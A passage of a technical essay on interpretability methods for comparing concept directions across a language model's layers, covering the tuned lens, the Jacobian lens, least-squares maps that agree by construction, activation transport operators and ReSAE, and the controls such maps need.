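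Outliers can hide this drift. Suppose two coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 at one layer and 1 and 4 at another. The similarity is 8/17, or 0.47. Adding a third coordinate with a variance of 100 at both layers raises it to 0.999.

Covariance drift is a reason to expect read directions to change with depth, because they depend on how widely the activations spread. It is a much weaker reason to expect write directions to change.

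Belrose and colleagues also applied the translator trained for one layer to the activations of another, and called the resulting increase in loss the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers, and had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity. This fits the idea that translators fail because covariance changes between layers. But the penalty and the similarity both also depend on how far apart the layers are, and that alone could produce a correlation.

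However, distance can't explain why the penalties are asymmetric. Translators did worse when trained on layers with the outlier coordinates and tested on layers without them than the other way around. This suggests that the outliers affect what a translator learns, even if they are unrelated to the concept a researcher wants to compare.

The translators also keep working after the model is trained further. Those fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and KL divergence on general text increased by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

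### Comparing two layers through translators

Each translator goes to the final layer, so none connects layer 10 directly to layer 20. A researcher can carry both concept directions to the final layer and compare them there:

$$\cos(A_{10}\,u_{10},\; A_{20}\,u_{20})$$

Alternatively, one can map the earlier direction to the final layer, then back to layer 20 with the inverse of $A_{20}$, and compare $A_{20}^{-1}A_{10}\,u_{10}$ with $u_{20}$. The two methods can give very different results.

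Suppose the stream has two entries, $A_{10}$ is the identity, and $A_{20}$ keeps the first entry and divides the second by 10. Let the direction at layer 20 be (1, 1). The table gives the cosines for two estimates of the layer 10 direction that differ by a small error in the second entry.

| Comparison | $u_{10}$ = (1, 0) | $u_{10}$ = (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.707 | 0.774 |
| Both carried to the final layer | 0.995 | 1.000 |
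| Earlier direction carried to layer 20 | 0.707 | 1.000 |

The two directions look almost the same when both are mapped to the final layer, because $A_{20}$ shrinks the entry in which they differ. The inverse multiplies that entry by ten, so an estimation error of 0.1 can raise the cosine from 0.707 to 1. The final-layer comparison is less sensitive to noise, but a high cosine there only means that the directions have similar implications for the decoded prediction.

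### What the tuned lens leaves unconstrained

The training procedure determines some parts of a translator much better than others. Let $h_i$ be the $i$th activation in a training batch, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the translated vector $A_l h_i + b_l$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the translation of a concept direction $v$ by

$$-\eta \sum_i (h_i \cdot v)\, g_i$$

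If activations in the training text have almost no component along $v$, the dot products are close to zero and the translation of $v$ barely changes. The step also adds only multiples of the vectors $g_i$, so any part of the translated vector that doesn't affect the decoded prediction keeps its starting value.

The tuned lens starts training as the identity map, so it leaves a direction that training neglects almost unchanged. Weight decay strengthens this tendency because the released code stores each matrix as the identity plus a learned part, and the decay shrinks the learned part.

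A high cosine between two translated directions may therefore repeat the direct cosine with little change. Researchers can check this by measuring how much the translator changes each direction, for example with $\lVert A_l u_l - u_l \rVert$. If it hardly changes either one, the lens adds no evidence about whether the directions need translating.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, conclude that the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity in roughly the first third of the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. In those layers, the tuned lens's vector for a word has a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, and the two lenses made nearly the same predictions when the researchers removed the learned offset. This can't count as evidence that early directions already match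 late ones, because the matrix was already the identity when training started.

In later layers, the tuned lens can instead add content that the activation doesn't yet contain. For a prompt where the model must identify Mars before answering "red", the lens gave "red" as its top word from 38 percent of the way through the model, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. A translated concept direction may therefore represent what usually follows from the concept.

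Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changes the lens's output, then removed each one from the model's activations and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the two outputs had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that was important for the lens's output but not for the model's.

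The match was weaker for the directions that matter least to the lens. Removing even the least influential ones changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model responds to directions that the lens almost ignores. Another experiment, in Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text, then compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

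### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no training. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, whose entries give the change in each output coordinate per unit change in each input coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues compute the Jacobian from an activation at layer $l$ and position $t$ to the final-layer vector at the same or a later position $t'$, and average it:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

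The average covers 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier. To decode an activation, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by $J_l$ and then applies the model's usual normalisation and unembedding.

Averaging matters because the effect of a change depends on the context. A direction for "basketball" might make the model name the sport in one text and mention a stadium in another. The average keeps the effect that the direction has across many contexts, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the model's disposition to say a particular word now or later.

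The residual update shows how the J-lens relates to the logit lens. At a single position,

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}} = I + \sum_{k \ge l} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}$$

The identity comes from the skip path, and the sum describes how later blocks respond to the change. The logit lens sets $J_l = I$, which amounts to assuming that they don't respond. The skip path doesn't connect different positions, so effects on later tokens depend entirely on attention.

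Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens assumes the same coordinates in all layers and that the J-lens corrects for changes in representation. This correction is compatible with a shared basis, because the J-lens takes its derivatives in the model's common coordinates. $J_l$ differs from the identity because the later blocks use the activation in their computations.

The J-lens also gives every token in the vocabulary a vector at every layer. If $w_c$ is the unembedding vector for token $c$, its vector at layer $l$ is

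$$v_{c,l} = J_l^{\top} w_c$$

The dot product of this vector with an activation gives the token's score, apart from normalisation. The vector is therefore a read direction, which is why the formula uses the transpose. Gurnee and colleagues also add these vectors to activations to steer the model.

For example, suppose the stream has two entries, the word "formal" has the unembedding vector (0, 1), and a later block adds the first entry to the second. Increasing either entry at the earlier layer raises the word's score by the same amount, so the word's vector there is (1, 1). The direct cosine between this vector and the final one is 0.707. The vectors differ even though both measure support for the same word, because the first entry affects the score only after the block adds it to the second.

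### Derivatives and fitted maps

A map made from derivatives can disagree with a fitted map even when both are accurate. For example, suppose the activation is $(p, q)$ at the earlier layer and $(p, q + r)$ at the later one, where attention brings in $r$ from an earlier token. Suppose also that $p$ and $q$ are unrelated, but $r$ tends to equal $0.8p$ because both tokens come from the same formal letter.

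Least squares maps the direction (1, 0) to (1, 0.8), which is the right prediction for ordinary text because the fitted map includes what usually accompanies the concept. The Jacobian describes what a small push would change. It maps the same direction to (1, 0), because pushing $p$ at this position doesn't affect the earlier token. The cosine between the two results is 0.78.

The two maps can also be exactly equal. If $x$ is an activation with a Gaussian distribution, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a smooth function $g$ computes the later vector from $x$ alone, Stein's lemma gives

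$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)^{\top}\big]\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary least-squares matrix. Gurnee and colleagues use this lemma to motivate a related lens for words that span several tokens. They note that real activations are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than one activation. Any difference between the two maps comes from these departures from the lemma's assumptions. The lemma concerns regression that predicts a later vector, so it doesn't directly describe the tuned lens, which is trained with a KL loss.

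Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked this concept among its top words more reliably than the other lenses on all six, and the tuned lens did worst. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two kinds of prompts where the next token was a period or a line break.

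On the tasks with several reasoning steps, removing the concept's J-lens direction from the activations also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses. This is good evidence that the J-lens finds directions the model uses, although the lens's developers also chose the tasks.

The ranking reverses for predicting the next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth and the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's low ranking here an advantage, because they want to see the intermediate steps. The choice of lens for comparing directions therefore depends on whether the researcher cares about eventual predictions or about the effects of a push.

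### How a word's vector changes with depth

The J-lens gives each word a vector at every layer, so researchers can compare thousands of directions without collecting example sentences. Gurnee and colleagues compare whole sets of these directions using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they compute the similarities between all pairs of word vectors, and CKA measures how well these similarities match between two layers.

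In Sonnet 4.5, the layers form an early block covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block, and a small late one. In some other models, the transitions between blocks are more gradual. Each word's vector can still change within a block with high CKA, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their similarities unchanged.

Another result in the paper is closer to a direct comparison. At the final layer, $J_l$ is the identity, so a word's J-lens vector is its unembedding vector, which is also its logit-lens vector. The cosine between the J-lens and logit-lens vectors therefore measures how close a word's direction at a given layer is to its direction at the final layer. Averaged over the vocabulary, this cosine is near zero for the first third of the model, rises to about 0.7 by around 58 percent of the depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers.

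The values from early layers may exaggerate the drift. In those layers, all the J-lens vectors lie close to a small subspace, and the lens's output is mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues do not determine whether early activations lack word-like content or the averaged Jacobian fails to find it.

The paper also examines concept vectors similar to a difference of means. Each is the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" some concept, minus the average activation for 100 other concepts. Approximating each vector by a positive combination of 16 J-lens vectors captures a median of only 6 to 7 percent of its squared length.

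Yet swapping one concept for another using this small part put the target among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. The remaining part, rescaled to the same strength, did so in only 5 percent, and J-lens vectors on their own did so in 88 percent.

If a concept's vectors at two layers shared the J-lens part exactly and were otherwise perpendicular, their cosine would be about 0.065. A researcher comparing them directly would conclude that the direction had changed almost completely, even though the part that lets the model name the concept was the same. The experiment shows that most of a concept vector's length can be irrelevant to one of its main effects, but it doesn't show that vectors at different layers are related in this way.

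A researcher can compare concept directions through the J-lens by taking the cosine between $J_{10}\,u_{10}$ and $J_{20}\,u_{20}$, which compares their average first-order effects on the final vector. Mapping back to layer 20 with $J_{20}^{-1}$ has the same weakness as inverting a translator, and inverting an early layer's $J_l$ would be worse because of the small subspace. It would be better to average the derivatives of layer 20's activations with respect to layer 10's, which gives a forward map between the two layers and needs no inverse.

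### Function vectors and visual tokens

Some directions have large effects that a lens can't decode. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Each one is the mean activation with worked examples in the prompt minus the mean without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

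Adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right answer 88 percent of the time. Without the vector, the logit lens ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens in at most 5.6 percent of examples at any layer. Adding the vector raised this to at most 7.8 percent. Nadaf counts 10 cases where steering succeeds but decoding fails among the 72 combinations of task and model, using a threshold of 10 percent for both.

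To test whether a better lens would help, Nadaf fitted a simplified tuned lens that gives each coordinate its own scale factor and offset. Of the 14 cases Nadaf counts, 13 remained undecodable. The other rose from 4.7 to 12.8 percent, barely over the threshold.

Nadaf concludes that differences in representation between layers don't explain the failures, but this lens can't rotate activations or move information between coordinates. It also minimises the squared distance to the final activation, so high-variance coordinates can dominate the fit, whereas the tuned lens minimises KL divergence. Layers that needed larger corrections tended to become less readable. The result therefore gives little evidence about what the tuned lens's full matrices would have recovered.

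A two-layer neural network trained to read the answers succeeded in 5 of the original 10 cases, where success meant beating an identical network trained on shuffled answers. No decoder succeeded in the other five. Nadaf takes the network's success as evidence of nonlinear encoding, but the network also begins with a full matrix, which the diagonal lens lacks, and this could also explain the result. Testing a linear classifier with a full matrix would separate the two explanations.

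These vectors also decode poorly. On average, only 1.8 percent of a function vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task under the logit lens, and 2.3 percent under the diagonal lens. That makes sense if the vector represents an instruction rather than an answer, since "name the capital" should lead to a different word for each country. The J-lens might also decode them poorly, because averaging over unrelated texts could remove an effect that depends heavily on the prompt. Comparing such vectors by the words they decode to would miss most of what they do.

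Visual tokens show another limitation of decoding everything at the final layer. A vision-language model turns image patches into vectors, called visual tokens, and feeds them to a language model alongside the text. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 of these models and found that the logit lens made only 24 percent of visual tokens interpretable, averaged across layers. Comparing each visual token with stored activations from image captions raised this to 68 percent.

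That method takes the cosine between a visual token at one layer and caption tokens at eight different layers, without any fitted map, and keeps the closest matches. Visual tokens from the input and early layers best matched caption tokens from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. This supports the idea that raw vectors from different layers can be meaningfully compared, but it isn't a clean test because the method searches a huge collection of activations and its cosines include any mean component those activations share. An AI model also judged which matches were interpretable, though it agreed substantially with human annotators.

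### Reproducing the Jacobian lens

An independent test on GPT-2 found no advantage for the J-lens over the logit lens. On 60 prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's predicted next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it ranked the token higher at 1 of 23 layers, with a median rank of 220 or 221 for both lenses. Increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 made no real difference. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence improved the early ranks up to twentyfold, but not enough to beat the logit lens.

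The next-token result is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens worst on that measure. The test also covered the following five tokens, where the J-lens should have an advantage because it averages over effects on later positions. It did worse there as well, by 8 to 9 nats in the small model and 5 to 7 in the medium one. This is stronger evidence against the J-lens, but the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't include prompts with a hidden intermediate concept.

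Researchers who reviewed the paper before publication had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger model. They reproduced several of the paper's experiments with an average over only 25 prompts, skipping the first four tokens because their activation vectors were unusually long. The outcomes may differ because of the models' sizes or because of the tests used. Running the intermediate-concept prompts on a series of increasingly large models, with each prompt easy enough for the model to answer, would help show which.

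## Does a successful map show that a direction is stable?

A successful alignment map shows that the later direction can be predicted from the earlier one, but not that the direction persisted. The researcher fits the map on the same tokens at both layers, so it also captures what the layers in between usually compute from those tokens. If a block reads formality from one direction, writes it to another and erases the original, a full matrix can still map the first direction onto the second with a cosine of 1. In the extreme case, the agreement follows from the algebra of least squares and would occur even if random numbers replaced the later activations. Fitting the map on unrelated text avoids that problem, but it still doesn't distinguish a direction that the skip path carried forward from one that a later block rebuilt.

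### Agreement by construction

Suppose a researcher fits an affine translator by ordinary least squares on the same sentences that define the concept. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the earlier and later activations for sentence $i$, and let the label $t_i$ be 1 for a formal sentence and 0 for an informal one. The errors $e_i = y_i - Ax_i - b$ of a least-squares fit with an offset always satisfy

$$\sum_i e_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i e_i x_i^\top = 0$$

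because otherwise a small change to $b$ or $A$ would reduce the squared error. Now suppose the label is an exact linear function of the earlier activations, so that $t_i = w \cdot x_i + c$ for every sentence. Then

$$\sum_i t_i e_i = \Big(\sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big) w + c \sum_i e_i = 0$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the errors over the formal sentences. Since all the errors together also sum to zero, so do the errors over the informal sentences. The map therefore predicts both class means exactly, and subtracting one from the other gives

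$$A\Delta_l = \Delta_m$$

where $\Delta_l$ and $\Delta_m$ are the differences of means at the two layers. As long as $\Delta_m$ isn't zero, the cosine after mapping is exactly 1. The proof makes no assumption about how the later activations arose.

Suitable values of $w$ and $c$ always exist for $d+1$ or fewer sentences if their activations are in general position, meaning that no activation is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1. This is because $w$ and $c$ together contain $d+1$ unknowns, and each sentence supplies one equation. Activations in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 coordinates, so the guarantee covers up to 769 sentences. Henry's sets of about 250 pairs contain about 500 sentences, so a map fitted on one of them would give perfect agreement in that model regardless of what its layers computed. Henry avoids this problem by not fitting a map.

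Here is the smallest example, with two coordinates and three sentences. The later activations are arbitrary numbers.

| Sentence | Earlier activation | Later activation |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | (0, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Informal | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Formal | (0, 1) | (7, −3) |

The difference of means is (−0.5, 1) at the earlier layer and (3.5, −4.5) at the later one. The direct cosine is −0.98, so the two directions are almost opposite. Least squares fits all three points perfectly with

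$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 2 \\ 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

which takes (−0.5, 1) to exactly (3.5, −4.5).

More examples weaken the guarantee without removing the problem. Let $r_i$ be the error left when least squares predicts the label from the earlier activation. With $n$ sentences split equally between the classes, the same algebra gives

$$\Delta_m - A\Delta_l = \frac{4}{n}\sum_i r_i e_i$$

The gap is small whenever a linear function of the earlier activations predicts the label well. Researchers mostly study concepts for which this is true, so a map fitted on the contrast sentences will tend to show agreement for those concepts. A ridge penalty makes the equality inexact, but a light penalty changes little.

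Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved a related limit for scores that compare whole sets of activations in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). A score that stays the same under every invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations whose width is at least the number of examples, provided the examples' activation vectors are linearly independent. They preferred scores that ignore only rotations and uniform scaling, partly because the relative sizes of activations along different directions carry information that an arbitrary linear map doesn't preserve.

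A rotation has less freedom than a full matrix, but some rotation still carries any single direction onto any other. Let $u$ and $w$ be two different directions of length one, and let $v = u - w$. The matrix

$$Q = I - \frac{2\,vv^\top}{v \cdot v}$$

is orthogonal, and because $v \cdot v = 2 - 2\,u \cdot w = 2\,v \cdot u$,

$$Qu = u - \frac{2\,v \cdot u}{v \cdot v}\,v = u - v = w$$

This $Q$ is a reflection. Following it with a second reflection that flips a direction perpendicular to $w$ gives a proper rotation that still takes $u$ to $w$.

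A rotation becomes informative when it has to fit several concepts at once, because it can't change the angles between them. If formality and sentiment are 80 degrees apart at layer 10 and 50 degrees apart at layer 20, no rotation can map both layer 10 directions onto their layer 20 counterparts. A full matrix can, because it can map any $d$ linearly independent vectors to any $d$ targets.

Non-linear maps have even more freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines maps meant to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. It proves that such maps always exist if they are allowed to be complex enough, and finds them in practice even for networks that can't solve the task.

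### Why success on unseen concepts is informative

The proof no longer applies if the researcher fits the map on general text and then tests it on formality. The formal and informal sentences were not used to fit the map, so it can fail the test.

Suppose the layers in between take $(p, q)$ to $(p, q + |p|)$. In general text, $p$ is as often negative as positive and unrelated to $q$, so $|p|$ has no linear relation to $p$ and least squares gives the identity matrix with an offset. In the contrast sentences, $p$ is always positive, averaging 3 in formal sentences and 1 in informal ones, while the average $q$ is the same in both. The true difference at the later layer is (2, 2), but the map predicts (2, 0), and the cosine between them is 0.707. A map fitted on the contrast sentences themselves would add $p$ to the second entry and give a cosine of 1.

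If a map fitted on ordinary text also works for a concept that was not used to fit it, this shows that the concept's directions in the two layers are related by the same linear rule that holds for ordinary text. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) compares separate models this way, fitting affine maps on data similar to the models' training text and testing them on steering vectors learned separately. The same procedure works for two layers of one model.

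But the linear rule may change directions. *Steering Awareness* provides a clear case in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to report when someone adds a concept vector to its activations. The paper's map from layer 28 to layer 41 reached a cosine of 0.85 on unseen concepts. When added directly at layer 41, skipping the layers in between, the mapped vector gave a detection probability of 0.503, against 0.502 when the original vector passed through all the layers. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326, hardly more than random noise of the same length (0.309). The map succeeded because it reproduced a change that the layers make. If the direction had persisted, the original vector should have worked at layer 41 too.

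Before this training, the model had similar linear structure, with a cosine of 0.79 on unseen concepts compared with 0.83 afterwards. But the vectors predicted from the earlier model did not trigger detection in the trained one. The directions that mattered for the report therefore changed, even though linear predictability stayed much the same.

The training objective also affects how much of the difference between layers a map absorbs. In model stitching, researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another through a trained layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that when an affine stitch is trained on task performance, a layer often scores as more similar to a different layer than to itself. The paper says this happens mainly because the stitch produces activations that the second network never normally receives but that improve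 its output. Maps trained to minimise the distance to the real activations did not have this problem.

The tuned lens is also trained on outputs, but its target is the model's own prediction, which limits how much it can improve on the model. Even so, a low tuned-lens loss is weak evidence about the later activation itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that distance also has a drawback, because it penalises errors in parts of the activation that later layers ignore.

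### Activation Transport Operators

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) use fitted maps to test which features pass from an earlier layer to a later one. They call a feature "linearly transported" if an affine map predicts it well from the earlier activation, and "synthesised" if the map does not.

They ran Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 coordinates per activation, on general text and collected activations for 250,000 tokens. They fitted ridge regressions on 60 percent of these and kept 20 percent for the final test. Each map predicts the activation at the same token position $k$ layers later. They then used a singular value decomposition to limit each map to a chosen rank $r$.

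Szablewski and Masiak compute the score for individual features of sparse autoencoders trained on the later layer. For a feature with decoder vector $d_f$, they compare $d_f \cdot y$ with $d_f \cdot \hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted activation, and report $R^2$, the share of variance that the prediction explains.

With layer 10 as the target, many features had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map spanned one or four layers. Fewer features did as the distance grew, and later target layers had fewer such features even at short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room for new features, while later layers delete old information to make space. The scores alone don't establish deletion, because $R^2$ also falls if later blocks add something unpredictable along $d_f$ and leave the old contribution in place.

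The way Szablewski and Masiak selected features makes their results look somewhat better than they would for an average feature. They chose about 5 percent of each autoencoder's 16,384 features, preferring coherent ones with strong causal effects, scored only tokens on which a feature was active, and dropped features with an $R^2$ of −1 or less. They didn't report how well the identity map predicts the same features. Over a single layer, the skip path might account for much of an $R^2$ of 0.95 without any fitting.

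To estimate how many directions take part in linear transport, they used canonical correlations. These come from pairing directions at the two layers, starting with the pair whose values correlate most strongly. If $\rho_i$ is the $i$th correlation, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

For target layer 10, the effective dimension was 2,198 at a distance of one layer, 1,453 at seven and 1,291 at ten. Szablewski and Masiak interpret it as the size of the subspace that the layers transport linearly. However, the formula measures how evenly predictability is spread, and multiplying every correlation $\rho_i$ by the same factor doesn't change the result. If all 2,304 correlations were 0.1, the effective dimension would be 2,304, although almost nothing would be predictable. The fall from 2,198 to 1,291 therefore shows that predictability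 becomes concentrated in fewer directions. The $R^2$ scores are better evidence of how strong that predictability is.

Szablewski and Masiak also replaced real activations with predicted ones and measured the increase in the model's perplexity as a share of the increase from setting the activations to zero. Replacing 5 of 256 positions produced 7.1 percent of that increase across a gap of ten layers and less than 1.2 percent across gaps of fewer than five. Replacing every position raised the figure to at most 13.5 percent across ten layers.

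Zeroing is a very lenient comparison. Setting every activation to zero gave a log-perplexity of 12.4529, the same as guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens. If the unedited model's log-perplexity is around 3, and the 13.5 percent refers to the gap between that and the zeroed value, the increase is about 1.3, which more than triples the perplexity. The maps clearly preserve much of the information the model uses, but they may also lose a good deal of it over ten layers.

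The most important limitation for stability, which Szablewski and Masiak state themselves, is that their maps don't distinguish features carried over from earlier layers from features that arise as linear combinations of earlier ones. The maps therefore underestimate how many features the later layers create. For example, suppose a block takes $(p, q, 0)$ to $(p, q, p+q)$. Features along the first and third entries both have an $R^2$ of 1, but the skip path carried the first, while the block wrote the third into a direction that was empty before.

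### Subtracting the predictable part

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, turn the same kind of map to a different purpose. They treat whatever the map predicts as old information and train a sparse autoencoder only on the remainder. For two selected layers the remainder is

$$r = y - (Ax + b)$$

They fit each map by ridge regression on 500,000 tokens, then train the autoencoders on 500 million tokens. To rebuild a later activation, they start with the reconstruction at the first selected layer, map it to the next selected layer, add that layer's decoded remainder, and repeat. They compare these reconstructions with those from ordinary autoencoders trained on complete activations, using four layers of Pythia-1.4B and several sets of layers in Gemma-2-9B.

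| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: activation variance explained | 0.823 to 0.902 | 0.780 to 0.864 |
| Pythia: average closest cosine between decoder vectors, 80 active features | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Pythia: probing accuracy from five features, 40 active features | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Gemma: probing accuracy from one feature | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Gemma: added loss with all selected layers replaced in one run | 1.591 to 2.371 | 0.743 to 1.093 |

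ReSAE reconstructs less of the variance, but in Gemma it does about half the damage when the reconstructions replace several layers at once. In Pythia, this advantage appears only with 160 or more active features per layer. When each autoencoder receives activations from an undisturbed run, ReSAE is better at every setting, and with 320 active features its loss is 2.398, close to the original model's 2.260.

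The comparison isn't entirely even because, by the fourth selected layer, a ReSAE reconstruction includes features from four autoencoders, while the ordinary reconstruction uses only one. This could account for part of the improvement in loss, but it makes the lower explained variance more surprising.

ReSAE also did worse on a test of removing an unwanted attribute while keeping the information a task needs. With 160 active features in Pythia and deletions at every selected layer, it scored −0.124 against −0.013. Poduval and colleagues conclude that deleting ReSAE features can also remove useful signal.

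ReSAE describes the remainder as the information newly introduced at a layer. That is accurate only if "newly introduced" means that no affine function of the earlier activation predicts it. Suppose the block in the three-entry example also brings in an unrelated quantity $s$ from another token, so that the later activation is $(p, q, p+q+s)$. Subtracting the earlier activation leaves $(0, 0, p+q+s)$, which is everything the block added. Subtracting the affine prediction leaves only $(0, 0, s)$. ReSAE therefore discards $p+q$, even though the block computed this sum and wrote it to the third entry.

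Vompa and Tammet make a similar distinction using rotations in their small logic model. They explicitly assume that the linear part is a change of view and the non-linear part is the deduction. This may suit logic problems, but copying a value into another direction is linear and still counts as computation.

Subtraction is useful for a concept direction because a cosine ignores length. If the map predicts a difference of (1, 0) and the actual difference is (10, 0), the cosine is 1 while nine tenths of the later difference is unexplained. A researcher can report the unexplained share along with the cosine:

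$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_m - A\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_m \rVert}$$

### Controls for a fitted map

Each of the following controls catches a different error.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Concepts left out of the fit | The map has fitted the directions it is supposed to predict |
| Shuffled pairs | The score would be high even if the layers were unrelated |
| Identity baseline | The map gets credit for what the skip path copies |
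| Random directions through the same map | The map sends most directions to nearly the same place |
| One long map against a chain of short ones | The match bypasses the layers in between |

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, is a good example of how to test a map on unseen concepts, though it compares models rather than layers. Hollowell computed vectors for 171 emotions in six versions of Gemma 2 and fitted a rotation with one scale factor between each pair of models, using four fifths of the emotions at a time. When mapped from the smallest base model to the largest, every unseen emotion's vector was closest to the vector for the same emotion, with a median cosine of 0.972. Because an unseen emotion may have close synonyms in the fitting set, Hollowell also left out whole families of related emotions and got the same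 result.

Even this didn't show that the models share a representation of emotion itself. Hollowell built the vectors from short stories about each emotion, and in a further test gave the two models stories on different topics. The rotations then matched the right emotion in 87.1 to 91.8 percent of cases. A simple word count, with no fitted map or language model, was right in 87.7 percent of cases when matching one way between the two sets of stories and 88.3 percent the other way. The words in the stories were therefore enough to produce most of the success. Researchers should run the same check when comparing two layers of one model, since both layers process identical words. Using separate sentences for each layer removes shared sampling noise, but formal sentences, for example, will still share formal vocabulary.

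Shuffling the pairs destroys the correspondence between layers but leaves each layer's activations unchanged. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) did this for regressions that predict the activation of an answer token, and $R^2$ fell from close to 1 to close to 0. Hollowell refitted the rotation on 10,000 shuffled pairings, and none matched the score from the correct pairing.

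*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) explains that a shuffled score need not be zero. For many similarity measures, including Procrustes, the score for unrelated activations grows with the ratio of coordinates to samples. Rotations can therefore overfit, even though the limit that Kornblith and colleagues proved does not apply to them. Searching for the best pair of layers inflates the score further. A model with 48 layers has 1,128 pairs, and the highest of that many chance scores can look impressive. Gröger and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on every shuffled dataset and comparing the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffle.

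In the earlier example with three sentences, the map still fits perfectly when the pairs are shuffled, and the cosine is again 1, provided the researcher also recomputes the later difference from the shuffled activations. This shows that the agreement was guaranteed by construction. For maps fitted on general text, shuffling whole passages is better than shuffling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and aren't interchangeable.

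The identity baseline is the direct comparison on the same concepts. Between separately trained models it is almost useless, as Zhou and colleagues found. Between two layers of the same model it can be high, and only an improvement over it is evidence that a map was needed. A mapped cosine of 0.85 is a small improvement over a direct cosine of 0.83 but a large one over 0.44, as in *Steering Awareness*. If the mapped cosine is lower than the direct one, the map is distorting a direction that had stayed in place.

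Random directions reveal a map that gives almost everything the same output. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

takes the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (10, 0) and (10, 1), whose cosine is 0.995. Any concept whose later direction lies near (1, 0) would then seem to match. Real layers can behave a little like this. In *Steering Awareness*, the differences caused by 18 unseen concepts started at layer 28 with a cosine of about 0.2 to one shared direction, and reached about 0.75 by layer 41. A test with random or mismatched concepts would show how much of the map's success comes from this shared direction.

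Random directions drawn uniformly from all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL may be too easy a comparison, since real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions. A harder test is to label sentences "formal" or "informal" at random and compute the difference between the two groups' mean activations at both layers. If the map predicts these meaningless differences as well as it predicts the formality direction, the layers are linearly related in general, and the map's success isn't evidence of anything specific to formality.

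The last control compares a map fitted directly from layer 10 to layer 20 with the product of a map from 10 to 15 and a map from 15 to 20. Let $e$ be the error of the map from layer 15 to layer 20. With ordinary least squares on the same text,

$$A_{10 \to 20} = A_{15 \to 20}\,A_{10 \to 15} + \text{Cov}(e, h_{10})\,\text{Cov}(h_{10})^{-1}$$

The long map and the chain agree exactly if the activation at layer 10 doesn't help predict the error of the map from layer 15. Suppose a block cancels the formality component $p$ before layer 15, and attention later brings in a similar quantity from an earlier token of the same formal letter. The long map can still predict formality at layer 20 from $p$ at layer 10, but the chain can't, because the component is absent from this position at layer 15.

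This could explain an odd result that Szablewski and Masiak leave for later work. For target layer 21, the average $R^2$ was lowest at a distance of ten layers and rose again at longer distances. If the features had simply been carried along the residual stream, a nearer layer should predict them at least as well. Chaining maps through the intermediate layers would test whether the maps between distant layers rely on correlations that bypass the layers in between.

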